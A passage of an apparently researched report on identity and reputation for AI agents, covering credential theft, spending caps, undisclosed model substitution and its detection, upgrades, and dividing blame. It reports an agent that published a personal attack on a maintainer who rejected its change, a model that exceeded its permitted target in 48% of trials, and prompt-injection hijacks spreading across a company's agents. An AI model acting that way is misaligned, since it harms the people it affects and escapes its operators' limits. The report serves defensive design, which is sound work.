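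Researchers keep finding new ways to hijack agents. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, described four research teams that broke AI agents within ten days in July. Their targets included Anthropic's browser agent and the memory that agents keep between jobs. In October, according to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026), researchers at Zenity Labs used one injection to mislead a publicly accessible agent on Amazon's platform for companies' agents. The access they gained let them reach every other agent that the same customer ran on the platform in that region. They could read private conversations, steal credentials and alter the agents' long-term memory. An attacker could therefore take over all of a company's well-rated agents through the least secure one.

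A reputation register can carry such instructions too, because ratings link to files that reviewers write and agents read. On a blockchain, the text may be permanent. In the ERC-8004 discussion thread started by De Rossi and colleagues, one contributor proposed labelling everything an agent reads from the ledger with its source, so that the agent can treat it as information rather than instructions. The contributor was unsure whether a label would be enough. A model that can mistake data for instructions may also ignore a label, so limiting what the agent can do is safer.

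### What a thief inherits

The defences based on vouching and payments rely on attackers having trouble forming links with honest parties, but a thief can use the links a stolen account already has. In SybilGuard's terms, the account already belongs to the honest part of the network. On Advogato, a thief could have used a member's stolen account to admit as many fake accounts as its spare capacity allowed.

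The same goes for Anduin, whose guarantees also assume that the buyer's existing suppliers are honest. In the earlier example, the furniture maker's purchasing agent and a bookseller's agent both bought from the dictionary service D. If M's operator steals the bookseller's wallet and pays M $30 from it, M's score with the purchasing agent rises to $30 under all three rules. A farm would have had to spend $30 at D to get that score, but the thief gets it with the bookseller's money and spends nothing at D.

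Deposits also don't deter thieves. In the Gatta example, a 46% stake was enough to make cheating unprofitable for the owner, but a thief loses nothing when the owner's stake is forfeited. The stake can still compensate the victims. If the thief takes half of the money clients entrusted to the service, a 46% stake covers 92% of their loss.

AgentValve works better here because it limits the money at risk, whatever the seller's reason for cheating. But a long and successful record raises that limit, which makes A a more valuable target.

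### Putting a ceiling on the loss

An operator can limit the damage in advance by capping what its agent can spend. The most that a thief can then take is

loss = daily limit × days until revocation

If the furniture maker's agent can spend $2,000 a day and the company takes 36 hours to cut off a thief, the loss is at most $2,000 × 1.5 = $3,000. Halving either the daily spending limit or the response time would halve that maximum.

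The amount a thief can take depends on how the system measures a day. The $3,000 figure is correct if the system releases the allowance evenly, at about $83 an hour. If the limit applies to any 24-hour period, the thief can spend $2,000 immediately and another $2,000 a day later, for a total of $4,000. If the limit resets at midnight, a thief who has access from 6 p.m. on Monday to 6 a.m. on Wednesday can spend three days' allowances, or $6,000.

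The spending cap has to be somewhere the thief can't change it, such as at the company's bank or in a contract that holds the money. Under a draft standard in De Rossi and colleagues' discussion thread, the person or company behind an agent would give it a mandate with a defined scope, an expiry date and a spending cap. Certain tokens would check the mandate before every transfer the agent starts, so having the key wouldn't be enough to move the money.

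A thief who takes many agents can spend up to the sum of their individual caps. In September, a criminal used a team of AI agents to compromise thousands of credentials in under six hours (The Hacker News, *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours*, 2026). If 1,000 of those credentials had each controlled an agent with a $2,000 daily limit, the thief could have spent up to $500,000 in six hours, even if the allowance were released evenly over the day. An operator with many agents therefore needs a limit on their combined spending and a way to revoke access at any hour.

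A spending cap covers only money the agent pays out. Service A also holds clients' prepayments and confidential contracts. A marketplace could limit the prepaid orders A accepts in a day, but a daily limit can't undo the leak of even one document.

### Cutting off the thief

ERC-8004 separates the owner from the wallet, so the operator can keep the owner's key offline and leave only the wallet's key on the computer that runs the agent. If someone steals the wallet's key, the operator can register a different wallet and keep the identity and its ratings. But a thief who steals the owner's key can transfer the token, and the contract offers no way to get it back.

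Replacing an agent's keys doesn't stop a prompt injection, because the agent will use the new keys to carry out the same hidden instructions. The operator also has to clear the agent's memory, or restore a version from before the attack, and fix the vulnerability that let the attacker in. If the operator replaces the keys first, the attacker may get the new ones too.

Clients need to know about the theft as well. Concordium's *CIS-8004*, a rival standard for agent registers on another blockchain, gives each entry a status, with fields for when and why it was revoked. A client can then refuse new work from a revoked agent and decide which of its earlier messages to doubt. This works only if clients check the status before each job instead of relying on a saved copy. The register also needs a rule for who may revoke an identity. If only the owner can, an owner who has lost the key can't revoke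 a stolen identity. If an administrator can as well, anyone who deceives or takes over the administrator can get an honest competitor's identity revoked.

Often the operator doesn't know about the theft, and the first sign is a change in behaviour, such as payments to unfamiliar addresses or work at unusual hours. Automatic alarms can catch this, but most of them will be false if thefts are rare. If a registry lists 10,000 agents and thieves take over ten of them in a month, an alarm that detects 90% of takeovers and wrongly flags 1% of the other agents will flag nine stolen agents and about 100 honest ones. Revoking all 109 would do more harm than good. Temporarily cutting their spending limits would disrupt the honest agents much less and still contain most of the damage.

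The same measure could be used when an identity visibly changes owner. A registry could count each report from before the transfer as a tenth of a report until the new owner has built up a record. Service A's 38 good reports out of 40 would then count as 3.8 out of 4, and its score under the registry formula would fall from 93% to 80%. More importantly, the score would change faster in response to new reports. One bad report would lower it to 69%, compared with 91% if the old reports kept their full weight.

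Discounting old reports makes a good name less valuable to a buyer, which weakens the retiring operator's incentive in Tadelis's model. A registry could restore some of that incentive by discounting the reports less if the seller leaves part of the sale price in escrow for a few months. The clients get that money if the new owner cheats, so the seller has a reason to choose a buyer carefully.

### Repairing the record

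After the operator regains control, the record still contains reports from the 36 hours when the thief was in charge. Ratings that the thief filed in A's name are worthless, and no score should include them. Complaints from clients the thief cheated are true, but they reflect the thief's honesty and A's security, and are poor evidence of how well A translates. A registry could keep these complaints in a separate security record, which would still warn clients about an operator who keeps losing control of its agent.

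ERC-8004 gives the operator only some of the tools for this. If the operator still controls the address that the thief used to file ratings, it can withdraw those ratings, but Ethereum's rules don't let it withdraw the clients' complaints. It can reply to each complaint with a note about the theft, but the contract's average will still include the clients' ratings. Outside scorers decide whether to take the note into account.

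If registries excuse complaints from a period of theft, dishonest operators will claim to have been robbed. M's operator could cheat three clients out of $40 each, blame a hacker, and ask the registry to set the complaints aside. Somebody other than the operator should therefore decide when the period started and ended, using evidence such as login records. The registry could also require the operator to repay the clients before it excuses the complaints. An operator who lied about a theft would then have to give back the $120, while an honest victim could cover the repayment from its stake or insurance.

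Finally, the registry has to return the identity to the right party, which is hard if the thief holds the same proof of ownership as the victim. Moltbook exposed codes of this kind, which were used for claiming agents, so an owner would have needed proof that wasn't in the database, such as control of a social media account linked to the agent. On an open blockchain register, nobody can reassign a stolen token, so the victim has to register a new identity and persuade scorers to connect it to the old record. Scorers could safely do this if the operator had named a recovery key in advance and kept it offline. Without one, they would have to decide between two parties who both claim to be the real service A.

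## Copies, upgrades and undisclosed model changes

Service A's old ratings can become misleading even if nobody steals or sells its identity. Its operator can keep the same key and change the model behind it, or start more services from the same model under other names. In either case, clients have to judge how well 38 good reports out of 40 predict the next translation.

### One model under many names

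Suppose fifty translation services run the same weights with similar instructions, and the model drops a "not" from one Polish contract in every 500. Each service has translated 100 of these contracts. The chance that a service has never made the mistake is 0.998^100, or about 82%, so about 41 services have clean records and nine don't. A client who switches from one of the nine to one of the 41 gains nothing, because both make the mistake at the same rate. If the registry pools all 5,000 contracts, about ten failures show up, enough for clients to notice the problem.

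Otsuka and colleagues treat two deployments of the same weights as one identity at the level of the model, even if they behave differently. To test whether the weights cause a fault, an investigator can give the same contract several times to another of the fifty services, one with different instructions. If that service also drops the "not", the weights are the likely cause, and the bad report is evidence about all fifty. If only the original service fails, its own instructions, tools or memory are the more likely cause.

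Good reports carry over less well than bad ones, because one failure proves that the model can fail in that way, while one success shows only that it didn't fail on that job. A run of 300 good translations makes a failure rate above about 1% unlikely on similar jobs, but not on tax rulings or on contracts that somebody wrote to trip the model up.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement describes a test in which a model faced a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond the target it had permission to work on. Without its production safeguards, the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48% of the time, while Astra never did. The result counts in favour of every copy of Astra on similar tasks, but it doesn't show how well any copy does the work it has permission to do.

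Even the description of a job can affect how well a model does it. In a made-up example, a model catches 90% of the errors in a translated contract when its instructions call the job a final check, but only 60% when they call it a first look at a draft.

Every copy of that model has the weights that produce both results. Different instructions might narrow the gap, but a client who wants any copy to check a draft should allow for it, even if that copy has a perfect record in final checks. Client ratings would probably not reveal the gap, because a client who later found many missed errors might assume that the contract was difficult. To see it, somebody would have to give the model the same work under both descriptions, and few clients have any reason to do that.

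### An announced upgrade

Now suppose service A's operator announces a new model but keeps the instructions and memory. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (Kang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to measure whether the agent still behaves as it did. The method describes an agent by its model, the files its operator loads (such as a persona, memories and standing rules) and the form of the task, then changes only the model.

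An agent's results vary a little even when nothing is changed, so the researchers first run the same setup twice. They count a difference between models as identity drift only if it is larger than the difference between those repeated runs and its 95% confidence interval excludes zero.

The test covered workplace decisions in 12 regulated fields. In each run, the agent first said how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. It then chose among several options in a scenario, and finally had to respond when its choice was challenged. In some scenarios a manager pressed for a shortcut, or somebody argued that the rule didn't apply. A separate model judged the answers.

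Three open models each worked through 96 test items five times in each of four setups, for a total of 5,760 runs. The setups were: with a persona and memories of resisting pressure, with the same files in a fresh session, without those files, and with an added note that the agent's infrastructure had changed but its values had not.

| Model | Followed the rules after pressure | Difference between repeated runs | Effect of persona and memories |
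|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B | 97.1% | −0.8 points | +5.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 94.5% | +0.2 points | +1.2 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 93.8% | −0.5 points | −0.2 points |

Compliance differed by 3.3 points between Gemma and GLM and by 2.5 points between Gemma and DeepSeek, and both differences counted as drift. The 0.7-point difference between GLM and DeepSeek did not. An operator who replaced Gemma with GLM would more than double the share of decisions that broke the rules, from 2.9% to 6.2%. The 2.5-point result is fragile because its confidence interval starts at 0.1 and the researchers did not adjust for multiple comparisons.

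Asking the agent about its intentions would not have revealed any of this, because in every run the judge rated the agent's stated commitment to the rules as strong or absolute. The note about unchanged values had no significant effect on what the agents did.

Ordinary ratings would also be slow to show such a change. A client who gave GLM ten of these decisions would have about a 53% chance of seeing no violation, compared with 75% for Gemma. A registry could learn more by running a fixed set of test jobs before and after each upgrade, as long as the operator can't recognise the tests.

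Under Zhao and Zhao's definition, service A is still the same agent after the upgrade, as long as its custodian authorised the change. In their procedure, the old setup stops accepting work and loses its authority to act. The new setup receives that authority only after it has loaded and checked the saved state. They moved one agent from Codex to another system, Muse, and back five times, and it completed its task on the first attempt each time. When they deliberately interrupted a task in another test, the agent resumed from its saved state and rejected a late reply from the interrupted attempt.

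A good reason not to define an agent by its behaviour is that a copy can behave exactly like the original and claim its authority, so behaviour can't settle which of the two may act. Obligations should also continue when an upgrade changes how the agent behaves. A client who prepaid $40 for a translation before the upgrade should still get it, and the operator shouldn't escape old complaints by changing models.

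But an authorised successor won't necessarily translate as well as its predecessor. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, the same persona and memory files clearly improved Gemma's conduct but had almost no effect on GLM's. Memories may also transfer poorly. Kang and colleagues cite a study by Goyal and Ray in which memories in a fixed format survived a model upgrade reliably, while compressed notes in ordinary language shifted accuracy by 9 to 13 points, depending on the direction of the switch.

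### How often services run a different model

An operator can also change the model without telling anyone. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who registers a valid identity, earns a high reputation and then secretly substitutes a malicious model. A more ordinary motive is to save money by running a cheap model while charging for an expensive one. Service A's operator may itself be the victim if the company it rents its model from makes the substitution.

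*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) investigated unofficial resellers of well-known models. It identified 17 such services used in 187 research papers, and tested eight models at each of three popular resellers. Eleven of the 24 offerings (45.83%) failed an identity check. Two resellers sold a "GPT-5" that most resembled GLM-4-9B, a small open model. These resellers don't disclose where their models come from, so the failure rate is probably much lower among official providers.

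Asking a model for its name is a poor way to check which model is running. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) told models from other companies that they were Meta's LLaMA, and most usually gave that name when asked. A model's score on a public test is not much better evidence, because a provider can recognise the questions and send only those to the model it advertises.

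### Statistical tests on the text

*API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test for providers that substitute a cheaper model for only some requests. The auditor needs the weights of the advertised model, and proceeds in four steps:

1. Send the service 200 different prompts and collect one answer to each.
2. Run the advertised model over each answer to find how surprising each word is, given the words before it. (Strictly, the unit is a token, which is a word or part of one.)
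3. Adjust for temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The auditor picks the one temperature that best fits all 200 answers.
4. Count the answers that are still far too surprising, and compare the count with the highest that honest settings would normally produce.

The score for each answer is

z = (total surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If an answer's expected total under the advertised model is 150, with a standard deviation of 12, and the answer scores 195, z is 45/12 = 3.75. The test counts every answer with z above 3. An honest provider's choice of temperature shifts the scores of all the answers together, so the third step largely removes its effect, but a substitute model writes some answers that remain unusual at any temperature.

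At each of 26 honest services, the test wrongly flagged no more than 6.9% of audits. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and used two to eight minutes of graphics processor time. The table shows how often the test caught a provider that advertised Qwen3.8-27B but answered 10% of requests with another model.

| Substitute | Short answers, fixed settings | Longer answers, default settings |
|---|---|---|
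| Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

The test was therefore good at catching a different company's model but unreliable at catching the previous release of the same model. The 0% in the second row also shows that a result can depend heavily on who serves the substitute model.

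Substitution is even harder to detect when a provider quantises a model, which means storing its weights with less precision to save memory. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell quantised models from the originals by their text, but accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing. They also tried model equality testing, an older method that compares two collections of answers word by word. It did no better than chance when only 20% of the answers came from a quantised model.

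Honest providers can also fail these tests. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit that flagged an honest temperature change 8% of the time. The audit estimated that another model had produced 4% of the answers in that case, and 53% when the provider had replaced the model for every request. These estimates distinguish the two cases, but the second is far too low.

### Model fingerprints

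A fingerprint is a pattern of behaviour that distinguishes one model from others. Zhang and colleagues fingerprinted models with LLMmap, a program that sends a set of chosen questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. They tested it on six services they had set up themselves, three honest and three that substituted another model. LLMmap wrongly flagged honest services 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. Model equality testing did worse, wrongly flagging honest services 4.67% of the time and missing 18.67% of substitutions.

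As with alarms for stolen agents, these errors produce many false alarms when most services are honest. If 50 of 1,000 services secretly use another model, the fingerprint would correctly flag about 48 of them and wrongly flag about 28 honest ones. So a failed check is a good reason to investigate, but not to cancel a record.

Hidden instructions from a provider can change a model's wording and make tests that rely on text unreliable. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead examines which tools the model chooses. An auditor offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and asks it to schedule a meeting. The auditor shuffles the order of the tools and repeats the request 50 times, then does the same in 19 other situations. If the advertised model usually picks one calendar and the service usually picks another, the auditor has evidence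 of a substitution. To see how large a difference could arise by chance, the auditor mixes the two sets of choices at random 1,000 times.

AgentProv told apart all 630 pairs among 36 models and never reported a difference when comparing a model with itself. The researchers then added hidden instructions to five unchanged models, using three versions for each. AgentProv wrongly reported that the model had changed in one of 15 tests (7%), compared with ten (67%) for model equality testing and eight (53%) for RUT, another text-based test. Model equality testing made this mistake even when the instruction was a single space. An AgentProv audit takes 1,000 requests and costs less than a dollar.

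The test's main weakness is that it can miss partial substitution. When GPT-5.4-mini answered 60% of the requests in place of GPT-5.4, the service passed. Wang and colleagues conclude that a provider has to run the real model for a substantial share of requests to escape detection, but a client could still get the cheap model for most of its jobs. A provider can also train a substitute to imitate the real model's choices. In one experiment, such a substitute passed on the situations it had trained on and failed on new ones, so auditors should keep some situations secret and replace them often.

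AgentProv requires access to a copy of the advertised model that the auditor trusts, such as the developer's own service, but not to the model's weights. Like any test of behaviour, it covers only the period of the audit, so the operator can substitute another model the next day.

### Signed hashes and secure chips

A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file. In practice, changing even one number in a model's weights produces a different hash. The developer can digitally sign and publish a model's hash, and service A's operator can list it in the registry. A client who checks the signature learns that the developer approved a file with that hash. The check takes very little computation, but it doesn't show which file the operator's computer loaded for the client's job, so an operator can list the hash of an expensive model and run a cheap one.

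Ramil and colleagues criticise an earlier identity scheme, in which an outside issuer vouches for the listed hash of an agent's model, because anyone who takes over the issuer can get it to vouch for another model. They propose also checking whether the agent's behaviour matches the listed model, which brings back the errors of behavioural tests.

Secure hardware can connect the hash to the computer that does the work. Some recent processors have a protected area that even the computer's owner can't secretly alter. The check works as follows:

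1. The protected area loads the software and the weights, and the system records their hashes.
2. The chip signs the record with a key that traces back to its manufacturer.
3. The client checks the signature and compares the hashes with the published ones.
4. The client sends its job over a connection that ends inside the protected area.

This signed record is a form of attestation. If the chip is sound, the record proves that the listed software and weights are in use, so the client has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the operator on that point. Somebody also has to inspect the software whose hash the client accepts.

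Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slowed a small Llama model on Nvidia's H100 chip. The protected version produced 15.38% less text per second when handling one request at a time, but only 2.88% less with 64 requests at once, which is closer to how a busy service works. The first word took 9% to 16% longer to appear. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites a higher overhead of about 20% for the same type of chip, and notes that many data centres use processors without this feature.

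### Proofs of a calculation

IMMACULATE needs no special chip. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, a kind of hash that fixes the model without revealing it. While answering a request, the server commits to the scores it gave each possible next word. An auditor who has posed as an ordinary client can then demand a cryptographic proof of how far those scores are from the ones the committed model would give. A large difference indicates another model, since rounding errors cause only small ones.

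Such proofs are expensive, so the server makes them only for a random sample of requests. This keeps the reduction in the server's output to about 1%. If a provider substitutes a model for a share α of requests and each check catches a share d of the substituted answers, the number of checks needed for a 95% chance of catching it is

N = log(0.05) / log(1 − αd)

With α = 10% and d = 1%, N is about 3,000 checks, which is very few for a service that handles millions of requests. Guo and colleagues assume that a dishonest provider substitutes at least 10% of the time, because substituting less often would save too little money. That assumption doesn't fit an attacker who wants to corrupt a few valuable contracts. If the attacker substitutes on only one request in 10,000, the same formula gives about 3 million checks.

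Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Binding Agent ID*, use proofs to show which program an agent ran. Their system, BAID, makes a hash of the program part of the agent's identity. It then produces a chain of proofs:

1. The person starting the agent has a face that matches the registered owner's, without revealing the image.
2. The agent's configuration matches the hash registered on a blockchain.
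3. In each exchange, the registered program processed a reply that really came from a named server.

Each proof includes a check of the one before it, so nobody can skip or reorder the steps. A thief who copies the agent's key can't produce a valid proof for a different program.

On an Apple laptop chip, each proof took 15 to 40 seconds to make and 14 to 93 milliseconds to check. A session with three exchanges needed about 162 seconds of proving in total. That delay is tolerable before a company signs a large contract, but far too long for a job that costs a fraction of a cent.

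In BAID, the language model usually runs on somebody else's server. The proof can show that a reply came from OpenAI's server, for example, but not which weights produced it, so every proof remains valid even if the company running the server changes the model.

### Right weights, wrong behaviour

Even if a secure chip proves that service A runs exactly the weights that earned its good reports, A's operator can still tell the model to skip the definitions in any contract longer than thirty pages, or connect it to a worse legal dictionary. An attacker can also plant a false term in its memory. The hash of the weights stays the same in each case. Otsuka and colleagues locate most identity-related weaknesses in these changeable parts (instructions, tools and memory).

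Kang and colleagues found that Gemma broke the rules in 2.9% of decisions with its persona and memory files, and in 8.8% without them, though the weights were the same. Removing the files changed Gemma's conduct more than replacing Gemma with either of the other models would have. A check on the weights would have detected either replacement but not the removal of the files.

In a more extreme case, Zhang and colleagues found that all three resellers sold a version of Gemini-2.5-flash that passed the fingerprint check but answered only about 37% of questions correctly on a medical exam, compared with 83.82% for Google's own service. The researchers suspect that the resellers ran the real model but limited how much it could reason before answering, which would save money. They could not confirm this without access to the resellers' systems.

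An operator can also publish hashes of the instructions and the list of tools, and BAID does something similar for the agent's configuration. A client would then at least learn that something had changed. Memory is harder to cover because a working agent constantly updates it. If the hash of A's memory changes, the client can't tell whether A has learned a client's preferred term for "liability" or stored an attacker's instruction.

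## Attaching the record to the weights, the operator or the credential

When a client complains about one of service A's translations, the registry has to decide whether to file the complaint under the key that signed the work, the model that wrote it or the company that ran the agent.

Attaching the record to the credential is the simplest choice, because every client can see which identifier the agent used for the job without further investigation. Open registers such as ERC-8004 work this way. Agents that use Google's A2A protocol can also publish a signed Agent Card, a file listing their skills and web address. But Otsuka and colleagues point out that operators write these cards themselves, and no outside party confirms where the model came from or how it behaves.

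Attaching the record to a model's weights pools the evidence from every copy, so clients of fifty services that run the same model can discover a shared fault together. Ramil and colleagues include a hash of the model in an agent's identity, but only as a partial identifier, because all agents from the same release share the hash and it can't show which of them did a job. Their scheme adds a key, measurements of behaviour such as response times and refusals, and a signed link to an owner.

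Attaching the record to the operator makes a bad record the responsibility of a party that can pay compensation, be sued or lose access to the market. The easily replaced identities in Gatta and colleagues' model have no such party behind them. Birch argues in *The Know-Your-Business Business* (2026) that checking a business has to come before checking its agents.

### Tying an agent to its operator

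*Infrastructure for AI Agents* uses the term "identity binding" for a two-step process. Someone checks the identity of a person or company, then links it to a particular instance of an agent or to that agent's actions. The link doesn't have to be public, just as a car's number plate can be traced to a registered driver without displaying the driver's name.

Suppose service A's operator shows its company documents to an intermediary, which gives A a signed statement that a verified company runs it. The furniture maker's purchasing agent can check the signature but doesn't learn the company's name. If A takes a prepayment and disappears, the furniture maker asks the intermediary for the name so it can sue. The paper leaves open who should be able to make such requests, and under what conditions.

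The intermediary also needs a reliable way to identify businesses. National registration numbers are unique only within one country. The closest thing to a global number is the Legal Entity Identifier (LEI), which the G20 and the Financial Stability Board introduced after the 2008 financial crisis. Each LEI is linked to a record of the company's legal name, address and parent companies, which the company must renew every year. GLEIF (2026), the foundation that runs the system, has explored using a digitally verifiable version for agents that make payments. It wants every agent to carry proof of the organisation it acts for and the extent of its authority.

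The last two items are delegated permissions. Many agents today log in as their user, so a service can't tell the two apart. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends "on-behalf-of" tokens, which name both the user granting the authority and the agent using it. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) says a translation service should then be able to verify that its customer is an AI agent, that the agent acts for a particular person, and that this person has allowed it to buy translations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that such credentials should expire, that agents shouldn't be able to pass them on, and that a material change to the model should trigger a new check.

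If the purchasing agent is allowed to spend $200 and hires a second agent, the second agent should not be able to spend more than that. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes tokens that enforce this cryptographically, so that each new holder can narrow the permissions but never widen them. However, Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain of agents trace the authority back to a person.

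Even a complete chain shows only who is responsible, not how well the agent will work. A correctly authorised agent can still obey a hidden instruction later. The operator might have no money, or live where the client can't sue. The party that checks identities may also be careless. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* cites TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without any checks. Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one.

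### Three choices and five events

The table applies the three ways of filing to the five events that can separate a record from whatever earned it.

| Event | Filed by weights | Filed by operator | Filed by credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | All copies share one record. Right for the model's faults, wrong for one operator's bad instructions | One operator's copies share a record. Right for the operator's conduct, but clients may miss a fault that other operators' copies share | A copy with its own key starts blank. Wrong, because clients lose the evidence about the shared model |
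| Upgrade | New weights start a new record. Right for skill, wrong for old debts and complaints | The record continues. Right for honesty and debts, misleading about skill | The record continues. Right for debts, misleading about skill |
| Sale | The record doesn't change. Right for the model, but no guide to the buyer | The seller keeps its record and the buyer's own record applies. Right, unless the buyer acquires the whole company | The buyer gets the record. Wrong, unless the registry discounts it |
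| Theft | The record doesn't change. Right for the model, but no warning to clients | The thief's jobs count against the owner. Right for security, wrong for honesty | The thief trades on the good record and the owner gets the complaints. Wrong |
| Restart | The new identity keeps the model's record. Right for the model, but the operator's frauds disappear | The new identity keeps the operator's record. Right, but a new company may escape it | The new identity starts blank. Wrong |

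Recording complaints under the operator's name can punish an honest business for its supplier's mistake. Suppose A's operator tries a new model version on 20 contracts before adopting it, and the version drops a "not" from one contract in 500. The trial has only a 4% chance of catching the fault. If the fault later harms a client, the operator should pay, because the client hired the operator and the operator chose the supplier. But if other clients take the complaint as a sign of carelessness, they may move to another service that runs the same version and meet the same fault there. The warning should therefore be attached to the model.

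A dishonest operator can escape its record by forming a shell company, one that exists only on paper. Arbel and colleagues note that many American states don't require a limited liability company to disclose its owners. Delaware's form requires little more than a registered address and agent, and the federal government has exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to it. M's owner could therefore return as N after paying a filing fee and spending an afternoon on paperwork. That is a bigger obstacle than a 12-cent phone code, but still a small one for somebody who has just stolen $2,000. Attaching the record to a company's ultimate owners would prevent this only where someone checks who they are.

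Arbel and colleagues propose the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. Its owners would have to disclose their identities, and a change of ownership would take effect only once it was on the public record. The law would recognise an action as the company's only if it carried the company's digital certificate. The A-corp would also own the money and computing power that its AI managers need, which would give them a reason to avoid damages and to share the certificate only with agents whose goals match theirs. A rating would then be attached to a company with assets to lose. The argument about incentives is theoretical, however, and an A-corp with an empty bank account would have as little to lose as any other shell company. Arbel and colleagues also expect that companies won't widely adopt the form unless the law requires it.

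A developer could escape a bad record attached to a model's weights, much as an operator could escape one by setting up a shell company. Changing a single number in the weights produces a new hash, so the developer could give a discredited model a blank record with almost no effort. To prevent this, a registry would also have to file records by model family, using tests that can detect when one model is a slightly altered copy of another.

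If the registry files reports under the operator, then after a sale A's good reports stay with the operator that earned them. A retiring operator therefore has no record to sell, and loses the incentive that Tadelis's market for names would have provided. If the buyer acquires the whole company, however, the record goes with it, and the registry needs to discount the record for the change of owner, as it would if a credential had changed hands.

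### Four records instead of one

No column in the table is right for every event, so a registry might do better to keep several records and file each fault under the part that caused it. *ARMS* (Kalu, Okorafor and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system that could work this way for open-source software. Its users would be maintainers, who decide which changes a project accepts. They often receive changes from strangers, and increasingly from coding agents.

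ARMS would collect a contributor's history and calculate seven security scores, covering such things as how quickly the contributor fixes vulnerabilities. One simple way to combine them is a weighted sum:

R = α₁S₁ + α₂S₂ + … + α₇S₇

Each S is a score between 0 and 1, and each α sets how much that score counts. Past work on widely used software would count for more. The system could then adjust the total for how long the contributor has been active and how well connected they are.

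The result guides the maintainer's review but doesn't decide its outcome. A contributor with little history would get extra checks and be asked for smaller changes, while one with a low score might need two reviewers for work on important software. ARMS treats missing information as unknown, not as a bad sign.

A reputation system for agents first has to establish whom or what it is scoring. Kalu and colleagues want it to distinguish at least the model family, the deployed version, the wrapper (the software and tools around the model) and the operator. A system that doesn't separate these might lower a trustworthy operator's score because of a risky wrapper that somebody else made, or treat several versions of a fast-changing agent as one. Agents' records should also refer to specific versions and show when a version has been withdrawn.

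A later version of the paper includes a case involving more than one of these layers. In February 2026, an agent built on OpenClaw submitted a poor change to a software project. After the maintainer rejected it, the agent published a blog post attacking the maintainer by name. *Acting with AI* (2026), a legal analysis, considers how a court might divide the fault in such a case. The operator's share depends on how much freedom it knowingly gave the agent and whether it ignored warning signs. The agent's developer or deployer may be mainly liable if the system could publish such attacks without specific permission or human review. In a layered registry, the operator's fault would go on the operator's record, and the developer's or deployer's fault would go on the wrapper's.

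Kalu and colleagues have designed studies to test ARMS but have not yet run them. They argue that Jia Tan, the account behind the xz backdoor, would have had a low score because it was new and had few connections, but the account was no longer new by the time of the attack. They concede that reputation doesn't stop an insider who builds trust deliberately, and they leave stolen accounts out of the paper's scope.

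### Dividing the blame for one translation

Suppose service A drops a "not" from a lease, and the mistake costs the client $1,200. A's operator had recently moved from version 3.0 of its model to version 3.1, adopted another company's software for splitting up long contracts, and turned off a second reading to save money.

ARMS has no formula for dividing the blame. An investigator could translate the lease 1,000 times with A's exact setup, then repeat the test with one part changed at a time. The results might look like this:

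| Setup | Translations with the error | Reduction | Share of blame |
|---|---|---|---|
| As service A ran it | 120 | – | – |
| Version 3.0 of the model | 60 | 60 | One-third, to version 3.1 |
| Different splitting software | 90 | 30 | One-sixth, to the wrapper |
| Second reading turned on | 30 | 90 | Half, to the operator |

A fifth test, with another company's model, produces 60 errors, the same number as version 3.0, so the investigator blames the new version and not the model family.

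The operator pays the client $1,200. If its contracts allow, it recovers $400 from the model's developer and $200 from the maker of the splitting software, and bears the remaining $600.

The registry adds one job to the record of each layer at fault and counts that layer's share of the blame as the bad part of the job. The operator's record goes from 38 good reports out of 40 to 38.5 out of 41, and its score falls from 93% to 92%. Version 3.1 is new, so its record goes from only eight reports, all good, to 8⅔ out of nine, and its score falls from 90% to 88%. Clients of every other service that runs version 3.1 can see this drop, which would not appear if the registry had filed the complaint only under A.

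These shares depend on the convention chosen for dividing blame. The three reductions add up to 180 errors, although there were only 120, because a second reading would catch many of the mistakes that the new version introduced. A rule that blamed whoever had the last chance to catch the error would put all the blame on the operator. The tests also require 5,000 translations, which is reasonable for an expensive or repeated fault but not for every complaint about a $40 job.

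### What a new agent inherits

Separate records also require a choice of starting score for each new agent. Suppose A's operator launches a service for German contracts. Starting it at 50%, as if nothing were known about it, would ignore the evidence from the operator's 41 earlier jobs. Giving it the operator's full record would credit it with work it didn't do.

A compromise is to give the new service no more than ten of the operator's reports, with the same proportion of good ones as in the operator's full record. The operator's reports are 94% good, so the German service starts with 9.4 good reports out of ten and a score of 10.4/12, or 87%. If its first three clients all complain, the score falls to 69%. If it had started with all 41 of the operator's reports, its score after those complaints would still be 86%.

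The same rule prevents whitewashing, as long as the registry knows who the operator is. If M's operator opens N, N starts with M's two good reports out of ten and M's score of 25%.

The limit of ten shouldn't apply to proven fraud. If an operator with hundreds of frauds passed on only ten bad reports to its new agent, ten small honest jobs would bring that agent back to 50%, the same as a genuine newcomer. An operator's new agents should still share one allowance of trust, including a single limit on prepaid orders.

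An operator's record is a better guide to honesty than to skill. The German service may run a different model, so a client should also check that model version's record on German contracts.

### When nobody can tell which part failed

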